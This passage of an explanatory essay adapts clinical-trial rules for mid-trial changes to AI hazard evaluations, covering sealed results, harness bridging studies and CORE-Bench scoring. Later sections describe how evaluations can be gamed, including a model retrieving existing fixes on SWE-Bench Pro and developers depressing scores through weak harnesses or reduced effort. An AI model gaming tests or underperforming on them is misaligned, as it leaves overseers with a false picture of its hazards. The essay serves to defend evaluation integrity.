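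## Making a change nobody foresaw

No adaptation rule or approved list can anticipate every change. The risk of an unforeseen change depends mainly on whether the people proposing it have seen the results, because without them they can't steer the change towards the conclusion they want. Even after they have seen the results, a statistician can sometimes keep the chance of a false positive at the agreed level, but that doesn't solve every problem.

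### Changes proposed without sight of the results

Sponsors sometimes learn something from outside a trial that would have made them design it differently, such as a side effect in another study or a new finding about the disease. The FDA often accepts changes made for such reasons, because the statistics remain valid if the trial's own results did not influence the change.

Suppose a trial of a useless drug records two outcomes whose results have a correlation of 0.7. A sponsor that switches from one outcome to the other without seeing any results still has a 2.5% chance of a false positive in a one-sided test. If it looks at both results and picks the better one, the chance is about 4%.

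A sponsor that knows its drug is failing can usually find an outside reason to change the trial. The FDA considers it very hard to rule this out unless the sponsor has had no access to comparisons between the treatment groups. It recommends several barriers:

- A *data monitoring committee* of independent experts reviews the unblinded results. Its main job is to protect patients and the integrity of the trial.
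- The statisticians who prepare the committee's reports work apart from the people who run the trial.
- *Firewalls*, which can be physical or built into the computer systems, keep trial staff away from any data that could reveal who got which treatment. A written plan records who may see what, and when.
- The committee sends the sponsor a recommendation without the results behind it.

The sponsor can also have the committee apply the trial's adaptation rules, or set up a second committee to do so. In either case, the FDA wants the members to carry out a plan they discussed before the trial, not search the results for things to change. The committee has seen the data, so it is the wrong body to propose an unforeseen change to the endpoint.

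The FDA suggests two ways to stop observers from working out a trial's interim result from its new size: keeping the exact formula for the size in a document that few people see, or allowing only a few possible sizes. If a trial can grow only from 400 patients to 600, an observer learns little more than whether the interim result was above or below a threshold.

Sometimes a few of the sponsor's staff need to see results, for instance to choose a dose. The FDA accepts this if those staff have no other part in running the trial, but it thinks sponsors can usually avoid the need by planning early.

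### ACTT-1: a new endpoint a month into the trial

In February 2020, the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) began ACTT-1, a trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir in people hospitalised with Covid-19. NIAID changed the primary endpoint during the trial.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 February | NIAID registers the primary endpoint: patients' condition on day 15, on a seven-point scale |
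| 20 March | The scale gets an eighth point |
| 22 March | The trial's statisticians propose a new primary endpoint, time to recovery within 28 days |
| 2 April | NIAID finalises the change |
| 16 April | The new endpoint appears on the public trial register |
| 19 April | Enrolment ends, with 1,063 patients |
| 27 April | The monitoring board reviews the results |
| 29 April | NIAID announces that remdesivir speeds recovery |

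*Efficacy and harms of remdesivir for the treatment of COVID-19*, a systematic review, reports the first two changes of endpoint from the trial's registry history. According to the trial's preliminary report, Beigel (2020), the statisticians who proposed time to recovery as the endpoint did not know which patients were getting the drug and had seen no outcome data. The trial had enrolled 72 patients by then, or 77 according to a report by the health news site STAT, republished as KQED's *Remdesivir*. Studies elsewhere had suggested that Covid-19 lasted longer than doctors first thought, so a single check on day 15 could miss a benefit that appeared later.

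The team kept the original endpoint as its main secondary outcome, and remdesivir did better than placebo on both the new endpoint and the original one. The median recovery time was 11 days with remdesivir and 15 with placebo. On the original scale, patients on remdesivir had 1.5 times the odds of being in a better condition on day 15 than those on placebo (95% confidence interval, 1.18 to 1.91). Clifford Lane, NIAID's clinical director, told STAT that the trial would have succeeded without the change.

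#### What critics said

Some critics objected to how NIAID disclosed the change. Drysdale, DeVito and Aronson (2020), in *The FDA has authorised remdesivir for use in COVID-19 patients*, pointed out that the new endpoint reached the register only 13 days before the announcement. Bier and Astrup (2020), in the BMJ's *Remdesivir in the plague year*, noted that neither NIAID nor Gilead, the drug's manufacturer, mentioned the switch when they announced the results. This criticism is fair, because NIAID could have registered the change on 2 April, and the two-week delay made it look as if a well-founded decision had been made late.

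Bier and Astrup also found it suspiciously lucky that NIAID had picked the one kind of outcome that looked promising in a Chinese trial of remdesivir. That trial's results came out on 29 April, almost four weeks after NIAID had finalised the change. Even if someone had heard them early, they would not have raised ACTT-1's chance of a false positive, because results from another trial are outside information. Gilead's employees joined discussions of the protocol and weekly calls, although NIAID made the decisions. It is better to keep a company with so much at stake out of such discussions, even if it hasn't seen any data.

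The most important objection was that recovery time matters less than survival. NIAID told a reporter that its statisticians had found through modelling that they might miss a meaningful effect if they picked the wrong day. Drysdale and colleagues took this to mean that NIAID chose the endpoint because it was more likely to give a positive result. Trial designers normally choose an outcome that can reveal a real effect, but the critics were right that blinding can't show whether the outcome is worth measuring.

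NIAID then offered remdesivir to patients in the placebo group, which limited what it could learn about the drug's effect on deaths. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist experienced in trials, called this "a lost opportunity". Lane replied that he didn't want to put more patients at risk of dying for slightly stronger evidence. *Remdesivir for the Treatment of Covid-19*, the final report by Beigel, Tomashek and colleagues, reported that 11.4% of patients on remdesivir and 15.2% of those on placebo had died by day 29. The confidence interval for that difference included the possibility of no effect.

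#### If the trial has already had interim looks

NIAID changed the endpoint before anyone had analysed the results. After an interim look, changing the endpoint can raise the chance of error even when the reasons come from outside the trial. This is because a trial may stop early if the old endpoint looks good, and patients who do well by luck on one endpoint usually do well on the other.

Yarahmadi, Dodd and colleagues worked out how to correct for this in *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* (2025). Lori Dodd also helped write the ACTT-1 reports. In their simulated example, a trial stops at the third of five looks because the old endpoint has passed its cut-off of 2.41, and the team then switches to time to recovery. A conventional single test would require a standardised result of 1.96 on the new endpoint, while the corrected method requires 2.09.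 The simulated result of 2.24 passes, although it would have failed the old endpoint's stricter cut-off.

Another Covid-19 trial, ACTIV-5, made an unplanned change to its endpoint. New outside data about one drug led the team to switch to death or the need for a ventilator, because regulators would find that endpoint more persuasive. *The statistical design and analysis of pandemic platform trials* describes the case and argues that only staff who don't know how results differ between the treatment groups should start such a change, carry it out or do the calculations for it.

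### Redesigning a trial after seeing half the results

Suppose a trial will test a drug once, at the one-sided 2.5% level, so the final standardised result has to exceed 1.96. Halfway through, the sponsor sees a result of 1.0, which is encouraging but weak, and wants to change the second half of the trial.

If Y is the standardised result of the second half alone, the original trial would succeed if

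(1.0 + Y) / √2 > 1.96.

That requires Y to exceed 1.77. A useless drug has a 3.8% chance of producing such a result. This probability is the *conditional error*, the chance of a false positive given the results from the first half.

Müller and Schäfer showed that the sponsor can replace the second half with any other design, as long as the new test has a false-positive chance of at most 3.8%. The sponsor could double the number of patients, add more interim looks or use a different statistical test. It then tests the new data alone at the 3.8% level. Vandemeulebroecke (2023) uses the same argument in teaching slides on adaptive designs. The conditional error is high after a good first half and low after a bad one, but its average over all the first-half results a useless drug could produce is exactly 2.5%. The average can't rise above 2.5% if every redesign stays within the conditional error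 for the first-half results that preceded it.

Bauer and Köhne had published a related method, the *combination test*, in 1994. The investigators calculate a separate p-value for each half and multiply them. At the one-sided 2.5% level, the trial succeeds if the product is at most 0.0038. A first-half result of 1.0 has a p-value of 0.159, so the second half needs a p-value of 0.024 or less.

| First-half result | Highest second-half p-value that succeeds: conditional error of the original test | Highest second-half p-value that succeeds: Bauer and Köhne |
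|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 1.0 | 0.038 | 0.024 |
| 1.5 | 0.102 | 0.057 |
| 2.0 | 0.220 | 0.167 |

A sponsor has to specify the combination test in the original protocol and can't choose it after seeing results from the first half of the trial. The conditional error principle also works for an ordinary trial whose sponsor never expected to change anything, so it is more useful for unforeseen changes.

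Without either method, a sponsor could raise the chance of a false positive from 2.5% to 6.2% by always choosing the most favourable size for the second half and then analysing the trial as if it had planned that size from the start. *Maximum type 1 error rate inflation in multiarmed clinical trials* (Graf, Bauer and colleagues, 2014) shows that the increase can be much larger if the sponsor also changes how it divides patients between the arms.

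Both methods need new data for the second half. Patients who have enrolled but not finished can be a problem, because early signs, such as a shrinking tumour, may already suggest how they will do. The FDA warns that using those signs to redesign a trial can raise the chance of error unless the analysis accounts for them.

### Problems the conditional error can't fix

*Changing the endpoint changes what the sponsor can claim.* Suppose the first half measured deaths, with a result of 1.0, and the second half measures days in hospital and passes at the 3.8% level. The trial has shown that the drug probably affects at least one of the two. It hasn't shown that the drug saves lives, or even that it shortens hospital stays, because the evidence on deaths made the second test easier to pass. The sponsor would need a separate test to support either claim.

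*The estimate of the drug's effect can be wrong.* Suppose a useless drug looks one point better than placebo in half of all trials at the interim look, and one point worse in the other half. After a good start, the sponsor collects the same amount of data again, and the estimate falls to +0.5 on average. After a bad start, it collects three times as much new data, and the estimate rises to −0.25 on average. Averaged over all the trials, the drug appears to help by 0.125 points.

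People who know the interim results may also treat or assess patients differently, and no calculation can correct for that. The FDA strongly discourages sponsors from making unplanned changes based on interim results without meeting the agency first, unless patients' safety is at stake.

### Aducanumab: an explanation found after the results

The US company Biogen tested aducanumab, an antibody that removes the protein amyloid from the brain, in people with early Alzheimer's disease. It ran two nearly identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 1,640 patients each. Both compared a low dose and a high dose with placebo.

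The drug can cause swelling or small bleeds in the brain, especially in people with the gene variant ApoE4, so Biogen at first gave carriers a lower maximum dose. *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer's disease* describes how Biogen then amended the protocol twice. The first amendment let patients who had these side effects restart treatment and build up to the target dose, and the second let carriers in the high-dose group reach the same maximum as everyone else. The trials had enrolled people at different times, so 29% of patients in EMERGE received the full dosing, compared with 22% in ENGAGE.

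In March 2019, Biogen stopped both trials after a planned futility analysis predicted that they would fail. That October, it announced that EMERGE had succeeded. According to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease*, EMERGE patients on placebo worsened by 1.74 points on an 18-point dementia scale over 18 months, while those on the high dose worsened by 1.35. In ENGAGE, the high-dose group did slightly worse than the placebo group.

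#### The case for the drug

According to *Comparative Analysis of Aducanumab, Zagotenemab and Pioglitazone as Targeted Treatment Strategies*, Biogen said that its futility analysis had used a less accurate statistical approach and that the company now had more data. *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer’s Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis* reports that the analysis had pooled the two trials. Pooling works well if both trials have results in the same direction, but here the poor results of one obscured the better results of the other. Reversing a futility decision doesn't in itself raise the chance of a false positive if the futility rule was non-binding.

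Biogen pointed to dosing to explain the result of ENGAGE. *Evaluation of cognitive, functional, and behavioral effects observed in EMERGE* reports that patients in ENGAGE received a total of 109.1 mg of the drug per kg of body weight, compared with 118.3 mg in EMERGE. The dose-related reduction in amyloid was 16.5% smaller in ENGAGE, and 31% of participants reached amyloid-negative status, compared with 48% in EMERGE. The FDA's clinical reviewers found EMERGE persuasive.

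#### The case against it

Biogen had good reasons for the dosing amendments and made them before the futility analysis. But it used them to discount ENGAGE's result only after it knew the trial had failed. In one-sided tests, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a single trial, a 0.06% chance of passing both of two trials, and a 4.9% chance of passing at least one of the two. Letting a company discount whichever trial fails therefore removes most of the protection that a second trial provides.

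*Is Aducanumab for LMICs?* adds that the low dose showed no benefit in either trial and concludes that the contradictory evidence should reduce confidence in the drug. The FDA's statistical reviewer also disagreed with the clinical reviewers.

In November 2020, the FDA asked its outside advisers whether EMERGE, on its own, provided strong evidence that the drug worked. One said yes, eight said no and two were uncertain. The FDA also asked whether EMERGE could serve as the primary evidence when considered alongside the other studies. None said yes, ten said no and one was uncertain.

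In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab on a different basis, using its accelerated approval procedure. It accepted the reduction in amyloid as reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, and required Biogen to run another trial to confirm that benefit. The agency argued that patients with a serious disease and few treatments should not have to wait for certainty. But at the November meeting it had said it was not using amyloid as a substitute for clinical benefit. The law allowed the FDA to change the measure after the results were in, but a protocol is supposed to prevent such changes.

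Three of the advisers resigned. The EMA's committee recommended against approval, and Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, restricted coverage to patients in approved studies. In January 2024, Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial, citing business priorities rather than safety or effectiveness. In later trials, two similar antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slowed decline. Those results make Biogen's explanation more plausible, but Biogen did not finish the trial that could have tested it.

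An AI developer could face the same temptation if its model passes one test for a hazard and fails another. It might find a fault in the failed test that would explain the result. Unlike Biogen, it could check that explanation within days by running a corrected test on new tasks. The evaluation plan should require that check before the parties set aside the failed result.

### Blinding when the developer owns the model

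A firewall at the testing institute can't keep an AI developer as ignorant as a drug company, because the developer can test its own model whenever it likes. With 200 private tasks similar to the official ones, it can estimate the model's success rate to within about seven percentage points.

The institute can still hide which official tasks the model solved. Suppose the developer sees the results of the 200-task test, looks for faults only in tasks the model solved, and gets five of those tasks removed. The parties correctly lower the cut-off from 87 to 85 for the remaining 195 tasks. A model can now solve up to 90 of the original tasks and still be cleared, so the chance of false clearance is 9.0%. If nobody knows which tasks the model solved, removing any five leaves the chance at 4.3%.

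#### Sealed results

To seal the results, the institute runs the test on computers it controls and stores the scores and transcripts where neither the developer nor the institute's own decision-makers can open them. A separate team watches for technical failures and can report, for example, that 12 tasks crashed without saying how the model did on the rest. The parties settle every requested change, sign the final version of the scoring rules and then open the results. The computers can log each access automatically, which gives a better record than most trials have.

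Sealing is weaker if the developer hosts the model, because the developer may be able to read the answers as the model produces them. The parties then have to rely on access logs and a promise not to look. They also need an exception requiring the separate team to tell the people responsible for safeguards at once if it sees signs of a severe hazard, even though this ends the blinding.

The institute's own requests can reveal results. If it asks for a longer time limit halfway through a test, the developer may guess that the model is running out of time. Such guesses would be less reliable if the institute considered changes only on fixed dates and for all models at once.

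#### Deciding on reference models first

Sealing the results offers little protection against changes that make the whole test harder. If a developer's private tests put its model close to the threshold, the developer knows without seeing the official results that a shorter time limit would help the model get clearance.

As in the draft plan, the parties should use reference models picked by the institute to settle these changes and the new cut-off before the new model is tested. This is the closest AI counterpart to ACTT-1, where the statisticians settled the endpoint before they had any results. Using reference models usually takes little effort and also shows how much the change matters, which blinding alone can't do.

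The developer may still know how the new model differs from the old ones. Suppose the developer proposes a token limit that none of the reference models reaches but the new model often exceeds. The limit would lower the new model's score without changing the reference scores. The institute should ask how many tokens, steps and tools the new model typically uses, and reject any limit that would affect it more than the reference models.

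#### Held-out tasks

Some faults in a test appear only when evaluators run it on the new model. For example, the model might find a way to read the answer file that no earlier model found. By then, people have seen results, and evaluators can't decide how to respond using reference models alone.

The simplest remedy is for the institute to hold back a random part of the tasks and, after the change, count only those. If 100 of the 200 tasks are held back, the cut-off is 41, and a threshold model has a 4.4% chance of clearance. Fewer tasks make the test less precise, though. A model that can solve 40% of the tasks is denied clearance 38% of the time, compared with 14% in the full test.

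The developer could also exploit the chance to start afresh by looking at the first 100 results, carrying on with the original plan if they were good, and finding a fault that calls for a fresh start if they were bad. If it always chose the better option, the probability of false clearance would rise from 3.8% in the original test to 6.7%.

The conditional error closes this loophole. Suppose the model has solved 43 of the first 100 tasks, and nobody disputes those results. Under the original plan, it would be cleared if it solved at most 44 of the other 100. A threshold model has a 13.6% chance of doing that. This is the conditional error, and any new second half must keep the chance at or below it. The parties could run 200 new tasks and clear the model if it solves 91 or fewer, which a threshold model does 11% of the time. A model that can solve 40% of tasks would then have a 95% chance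 of clearance, compared with 82% under the original plan. If the model had solved 50 of the first 100 tasks, the conditional error would be only 0.6%, and a redesign could do little to improve its chance of clearance.

This calculation holds only if the new tasks are drawn at random from the same pool and the parties check any other change, such as a new harness, on a reference model.

If the fault also affects the first 100 results, the parties have to correct them with the draft plan's blinded procedure for scoring corrections before they calculate the conditional error.

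Once all 200 results are in and the model has failed, the conditional error is zero. No redesign can then produce a valid clearance from the same test. The developer can ask for a new test, but the new test needs its own share of an error budget that the parties agreed on before the first test. If they didn't set any aside, the developer should improve the model's safeguards or accept the stricter decision. Running a new test is so quick and cheap that the developer will be tempted to call it a correction.

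## Updating elicitation, harness and scoring

Many changes to an evaluation plan concern the software around the model or the rules for marking its answers. Either kind of change can shift a score by tens of percentage points while the model stays the same, even if it looks like maintenance. The parties then have to decide whether to adjust the threshold to match.

### CORE-Bench: three scores for one model

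CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers. In its hardest version, the agent gets a paper's code, installs the required software, runs the code and answers questions about the output. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) team built a standard harness for these tasks, CORE-Agent, to compare models under equal conditions. In late 2025, Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.5 solved 42% of the tasks with CORE-Agent, while the older Opus 4.1 had solved 51%.

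Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the team, then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and it solved 78%. The team confirmed the result and checked the marking, as *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes. Some tasks had exact answers, and the marking rule rejected tiny rounding differences. Others were vague enough to allow a second valid reading. The team manually marked the model's answers to eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth, which needed a dataset that was no longer online. These changes raised the score to 95%.

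Other models responded differently to the new harness:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

The team doesn't know why. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Chance may also play a part, because the leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists only one run for each Claude Code entry. Its percentages correspond to 45 tasks, so luck could easily explain Opus 4.1's loss of four tasks, but not Opus 4.5's gain of 16.

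This case shows a weakness in the draft plan for the 200-task suite, which accepts a new harness if one reference model solves at least as many tasks with it as with the old one. With Opus 4.1 as the reference model, Claude Code would have failed that check, and the parties would have kept testing Opus 4.5 with the old harness, which understated its capability by almost half.

The marking errors had gone unnoticed because the best agents solved only about 20% of the tasks when the team wrote the marking rules. Stronger agents found correct methods that the rules did not cover. The leaderboard gives a hand-checked score only for Opus 4.5, so its 95% and another model's 62% were marked in different ways. The team also describes rechecking only answers marked wrong, which can only raise a score. In a safety test, overestimating a model's ability is the more cautious error, but it still makes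 models hard to compare.

The team had planned to open a private test set, based on different papers, once scores passed 80%. With the new harness alone, Opus 4.5 scored just under 80%, and the marking corrections raised its score above that. A trigger like this should specify which harness counts and whether the score is the automatic or the corrected one. Nobody stood to gain from how these were decided here, but a developer with a model at 78% might.

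### How large is the harness effect?

Papers presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, disagree about how much the harness affects scores. *How good is your harness?* separates the contributions of model and harness to scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and concludes that picking the best harness improves scores about as much as picking the best model. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks from a related benchmark. For a given model, pass rates differed by at most eight percentage points, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. Token use differed far more, with one harness using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

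Time limits explain part of the disagreement. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found that moving OpenAI models from Codex, the company's own harness, to Terminus-2 lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. Allowing more time for each task closed the gap, so the models could do the work in Terminus-2 but needed longer.

The other difficulty is that scores vary by chance from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus repeated unchanged set-ups and found that single runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Many harness comparisons run each combination only once, so they can't separate a harness effect from chance variation.

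In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) added the missing reruns. They tested seven models in three widely used harnesses, mainly on SWE-bench Verified, where models must fix real software faults. On its 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered 13% of outcomes in a typical comparison, and rerunning the same harness also altered 13%. On 445 easier tasks, they could show that eight of 12 differences between two harnesses were no larger than five points.

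The exceptions were large and depended on the model. The harness OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other two with one model and 14 points above one of them with another. The lower score was probably due to a limit on the length of each response. OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue after a response was cut off, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed.

Other comparisons also found mostly modest effects and a few very large ones. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), scores varied by 5.0 to 9.5 points across harnesses for nine models, and by 39.2 points for a Qwen model. Epoch AI, a research group, found that changing the harness on SWE-bench Verified shifted scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI considers weaker models the most sensitive to the harness, although on CORE-Bench the strongest model gained the most.

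Liu and Han provide the best evidence on mature harnesses because they measured chance variation directly. For most models, switching between two good harnesses probably changes the score by five points or less. But nobody can tell beforehand which models will be exceptions, and in the 200-task plan even a five-point drop makes false clearance far more likely.

### Prompts, marking and human judgement

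Prompt wording used to be the main worry. Sclar et al. (2024) found that prompt design could move scores by tens of points. Epoch AI tested a newer reasoning model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, using several prompts and sampling settings. Scores ranged from 74% to 80%, no more than the variation between repeated runs.

Smaller models' results remain sensitive to evaluation settings. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks of truthfulness, bias, toxicity and excessive refusal. They varied the prompt, the randomness of the answers, the number of worked examples and the scoring method. On every benchmark, some settings reversed the order of at least two models. On XSTest, which measures excessive refusal, an evaluator could produce any of the six possible rankings by choosing the settings. For one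 pair of models on TruthfulQA, 48% of the settings produced a different order from the majority.

Li and colleagues also ran one model through three standard evaluation packages with nominally identical settings. Its scores differed by about 22 points on each of two benchmarks. The packages marked answers differently. One compared the model's probabilities for the full answers, while another compared its probabilities for the letters A to D. These results come from small models, so they are weak evidence of how far a frontier model's score would move. But they show that naming a benchmark in an evaluation plan doesn't specify how to mark it.

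Replacing automatic marking with human judgement can change scores just as much. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written code changes, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. After adjusting for the maintainers' strictness (they accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had actually adopted), their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score. In an earlier METR study of 18 tasks, 38% of attempts passed the automatic tests, but none of the 15 attempts METR reviewed was ready to use.

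The maintainers rejected some of the code for its style, which an attacker would not care about. A safety evaluation that uses human reviewers should therefore ask them whether the attack works, not whether they would be happy to maintain the code. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults.

### Three changes that need different responses

Suppose a model's score rises from 40% to 55% after an update. The right response depends on what the update changed.

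Better elicitation raises the score by revealing ability that the model already had. The threshold stays the same, even if a developer objects that the parties chose it with the old harness in mind, because an attacker with a better harness can do more harm.

By contrast, if the plan clears any model that scores no higher than an older, safe one, evaluators have to run both models in the new harness, which can legitimately raise the cut-off. But if the older model now solves 52% of the tasks and the threshold is 50%, it is no longer a safe standard, and evaluators need to review its own clearance.

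**A scoring error** means the marks were wrong. The parties correct the scoring rule and use it to re-mark the stored answers of every model they are still comparing, including the answers that passed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, were broken. Some automatic tests rejected correct solutions and others accepted incomplete ones, so correcting the errors can raise or lower a score. The threshold stays the same. If the correction removes tasks, the parties recalculate the cut-off, as in the draft plan.

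**A new scale** changes what a given score means, so the parties need a new threshold. Suppose the 200-task plan replaces automatic tests with human reviewers, who accept 60% of the solutions that pass the tests. A model at the old threshold, which solved half of the tasks, now solves 30%. The cut-off has to fall from 87 solved tasks to 48 to keep the chance of false clearance below 5%. If the parties left it at 87, they would clear almost every model at the threshold.

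Changing the statistical method can also change the scale on which results are measured. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), reasonable alternatives to its usual curve lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If a plan's threshold were a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a model measured at 50 hours could fall below it, to 32.5 hours, with no new test runs.

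The Terminal-Bench team now numbers its versions by the work an update requires. A change to tasks, prompts, tools or resources requires a *rerun*, a change to the marking requires a *regrade*, and a change to documentation allows *reuse* of the old results. An evaluation plan could adopt these labels, but it would need a fourth for changes that require a new threshold.

### A bridging procedure

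A bridging study runs the same models on the old and new versions of a test to measure how the update changes scores. After an audit found faults in 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 combinations of model and harness on both the old and the corrected tasks. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.958). In *DeepSWE v1.1*, an update to another coding benchmark, score changes for ten configurations ranged from −3.8 to +9.1 points. Because the changes varied across configurations, no single conversion factor would have worked for either benchmark.

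A developer and a testing institute could proceed as follows:

1. They freeze both versions, including prompts, tools, time and token limits, and marking rules.
2. The institute picks several reference models, including a recent one from the developer, one from another company and one close to the threshold.
3. The parties set the acceptance limits before anyone runs the new version on these models.
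4. The institute runs each reference model several times under both versions.
5. It runs the new model under both versions, and the parties report both scores.
6. The result that indicates higher ability decides clearance.

Step 6 protects against a new version that suits the reference models but not the new model. The acceptance limits determine whether the parties may stop using the old version.

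#### A worked example

Suppose the parties want to replace the harness in the 200-task plan. They agree that it may cost no reference model more than three percentage points. To meet that limit, the whole 90% confidence interval for each model's difference must lie above −3. The institute runs three models eight times in each harness, with these invented results:

| Reference model | Old harness | New harness | Difference (90% interval) | Within the limit? |
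|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, another company's model | 31.0% | 33.5% | +2.5 (+1.0 to +4.0) | Yes |
| B, the developer's last model | 40.0% | 44.0% | +4.0 (+2.5 to +5.5) | Yes |
| C, a model above the threshold | 54.0% | 49.5% | −4.5 (−6.0 to −3.0) | No |

The average difference is +0.7 points, so the new harness would have passed a limit on the average. But Model C is nearest the threshold, and the new harness makes it appear to fall below it. The transcripts might show that the harness cuts off C's long answers. The parties keep the old harness and can submit a repaired version of the new one for another bridging study.

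The new model solves 81 of the 200 tasks in the old harness (40.5%, 95% interval 34% to 47%) and 95 in the new one (47.5%, 95% interval 41% to 54%). The cut-off is 87, so the model would be cleared only on the old result. The higher result governs, so the model isn't cleared.

The developer has to show that its model is below 50%, and a result whose interval extends to 54% can't show that. This holds even though the two intervals overlap and the model may have scored high by chance in the new harness. The new harness's failure with model C doesn't help the developer either, because that fault made model C look weaker.

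#### What the procedure costs

Running two tests and using the higher score makes clearance harder to get. If repeated runs differ on 13% of tasks, as Liu and Han found, and both harnesses are equally good, the chance of false clearance falls from 3.8% to about 1.6%. But a model that can solve 40% of the tasks fails to clear about 20% of the time, up from 14%. The parties shouldn't raise the cut-off to compensate, because if one harness is much weaker, the other provides the only real test, and with a cut-off of 90, that test alone would clear a threshold model about 9% of the time.

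The bridging study takes 9,600 attempts, 48 times as many as one clearance test. With fewer runs, the intervals would be wider and more good harnesses would fail. With eight runs, an equally good harness meets the limit for all three models about 87% of the time, and one that lowers a particular model's score by three points has about a 5% chance of meeting the limit for that model. A harness that weak would still raise the chance of false clearance to 18%, so a stricter limit would be better where attempts are cheap. Where each attempt costs hundreds of dollars, the parties could skip most of the study and keep using both harnesses.

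#### When the higher score is not higher ability

A higher score can also come from cheating. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, found that Opus 4.8 had retrieved an existing fix in 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-Bench Pro. When Cursor removed the files' history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Liu and Han discarded early runs for the same reason.

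If the old version of a test leaks answers, its higher score shouldn't block clearance, but the developer shouldn't decide which solutions to discount. The parties can use the draft plan's blinded procedure for scoring corrections instead. They also need to decide beforehand what counts as cheating. A model that looks up published techniques is showing a relevant ability, because real attackers can do the same, but finding the task's own answer file doesn't show that ability.

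### Which harness should decide clearance?

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that a fair comparison needs either one locked harness for every model or a study of every combination of model and harness. Epoch AI says a standard harness is usually enough to compare models, but measuring the limit of their capabilities requires leading products such as Claude Code. It warns that tuning a harness to each model risks also tuning it to the test.

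Clearance depends on the most a model can do, so a plan should let evaluators tune the harness to the new model, using tasks kept separate from the official ones. If CORE-Agent had been locked, Opus 4.5 would have scored below the model it replaced. A locked harness appeals to reviewers mainly because the developer can't manipulate it later. It is still useful in the bridging study, where evaluators can use it to tell whether a score changed because of the model or the software.

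### Signs of abuse

*Choosing the harness after seeing scores* is the easiest abuse to commit. If a developer tries five equally good harnesses on a threshold model and reports only the lowest score, the chance of false clearance rises from 3.8% to about 10%, assuming the same variation between runs. It rises further if one harness is weaker than the others. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes a program that searches for better harnesses automatically. The program raised one small model's best reported score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 35.5% to 37.6%. A developer could presumably use the same kind of program to find a harness that lowers scores.

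Li and colleagues offer a partial remedy. Before the analysis, they made a timestamped record of their permitted settings and main measure, and they stated which comparisons and thresholds they had chosen after seeing results. A developer should do the same and give the institute a log of every run, including those it abandoned. The institute should question any harness that was added to the plan only after weeks of private testing.

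*Spending less effort on the model under review* is harder to detect because it requires no change to the plan. The institute can compare the new model's tokens per task, number of attempts and days of prompt tuning with those of the reference models. It can also check whether the new model's attempts were cut off by a time or length limit more often.

The developer's marketing provides another check. If a company launches a model with a high coding score from its best harness, it should not use a simpler harness to show that the model is poor at hacking. The plan could require the safety tests to use a harness at least as strong as any used for the developer's public results, with equal limits.

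*Correcting only the convenient errors* leaves a visible pattern in which every fix moves the new model's score in the same direction. Honest corrections can leave the same pattern, as they did with CORE-Bench, where the old rules were too strict. The institute should therefore ask whether the developer checked every task or only those its model solved.

A developer could argue for a higher threshold by claiming that better elicitation has created a new scale. The institute can test this claim by checking whether the same stored answer would get a different mark. If the marks stay the same and the model produces better answers, the scale hasn't changed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page makes this easier to check with a public record of each harness update, its version number and its expected effect on scores. After a major upgrade in February 2026 raised scores significantly, Epoch AI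 retested key models and removed the older results from its default graph.

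## Retiring saturated tests and adding new ones

A bridging study lets the parties replace a harness or a marking rule, but the tasks also need replacing once leading models solve nearly all of them. A plan that lasts several years may outlast all its original tests. Some clinical trials have replaced every original treatment while keeping the same rules for comparing treatments.

### Trials that treatments can join and leave

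A *master protocol* is one protocol for several comparisons. In a *platform trial*, which often has no planned end, researchers can add or drop treatments under a master protocol while the trial runs. Adding a treatment still requires an amendment, but it is short because the hospitals, outcome measures and monitoring committee are already in place.

#### STAMPEDE

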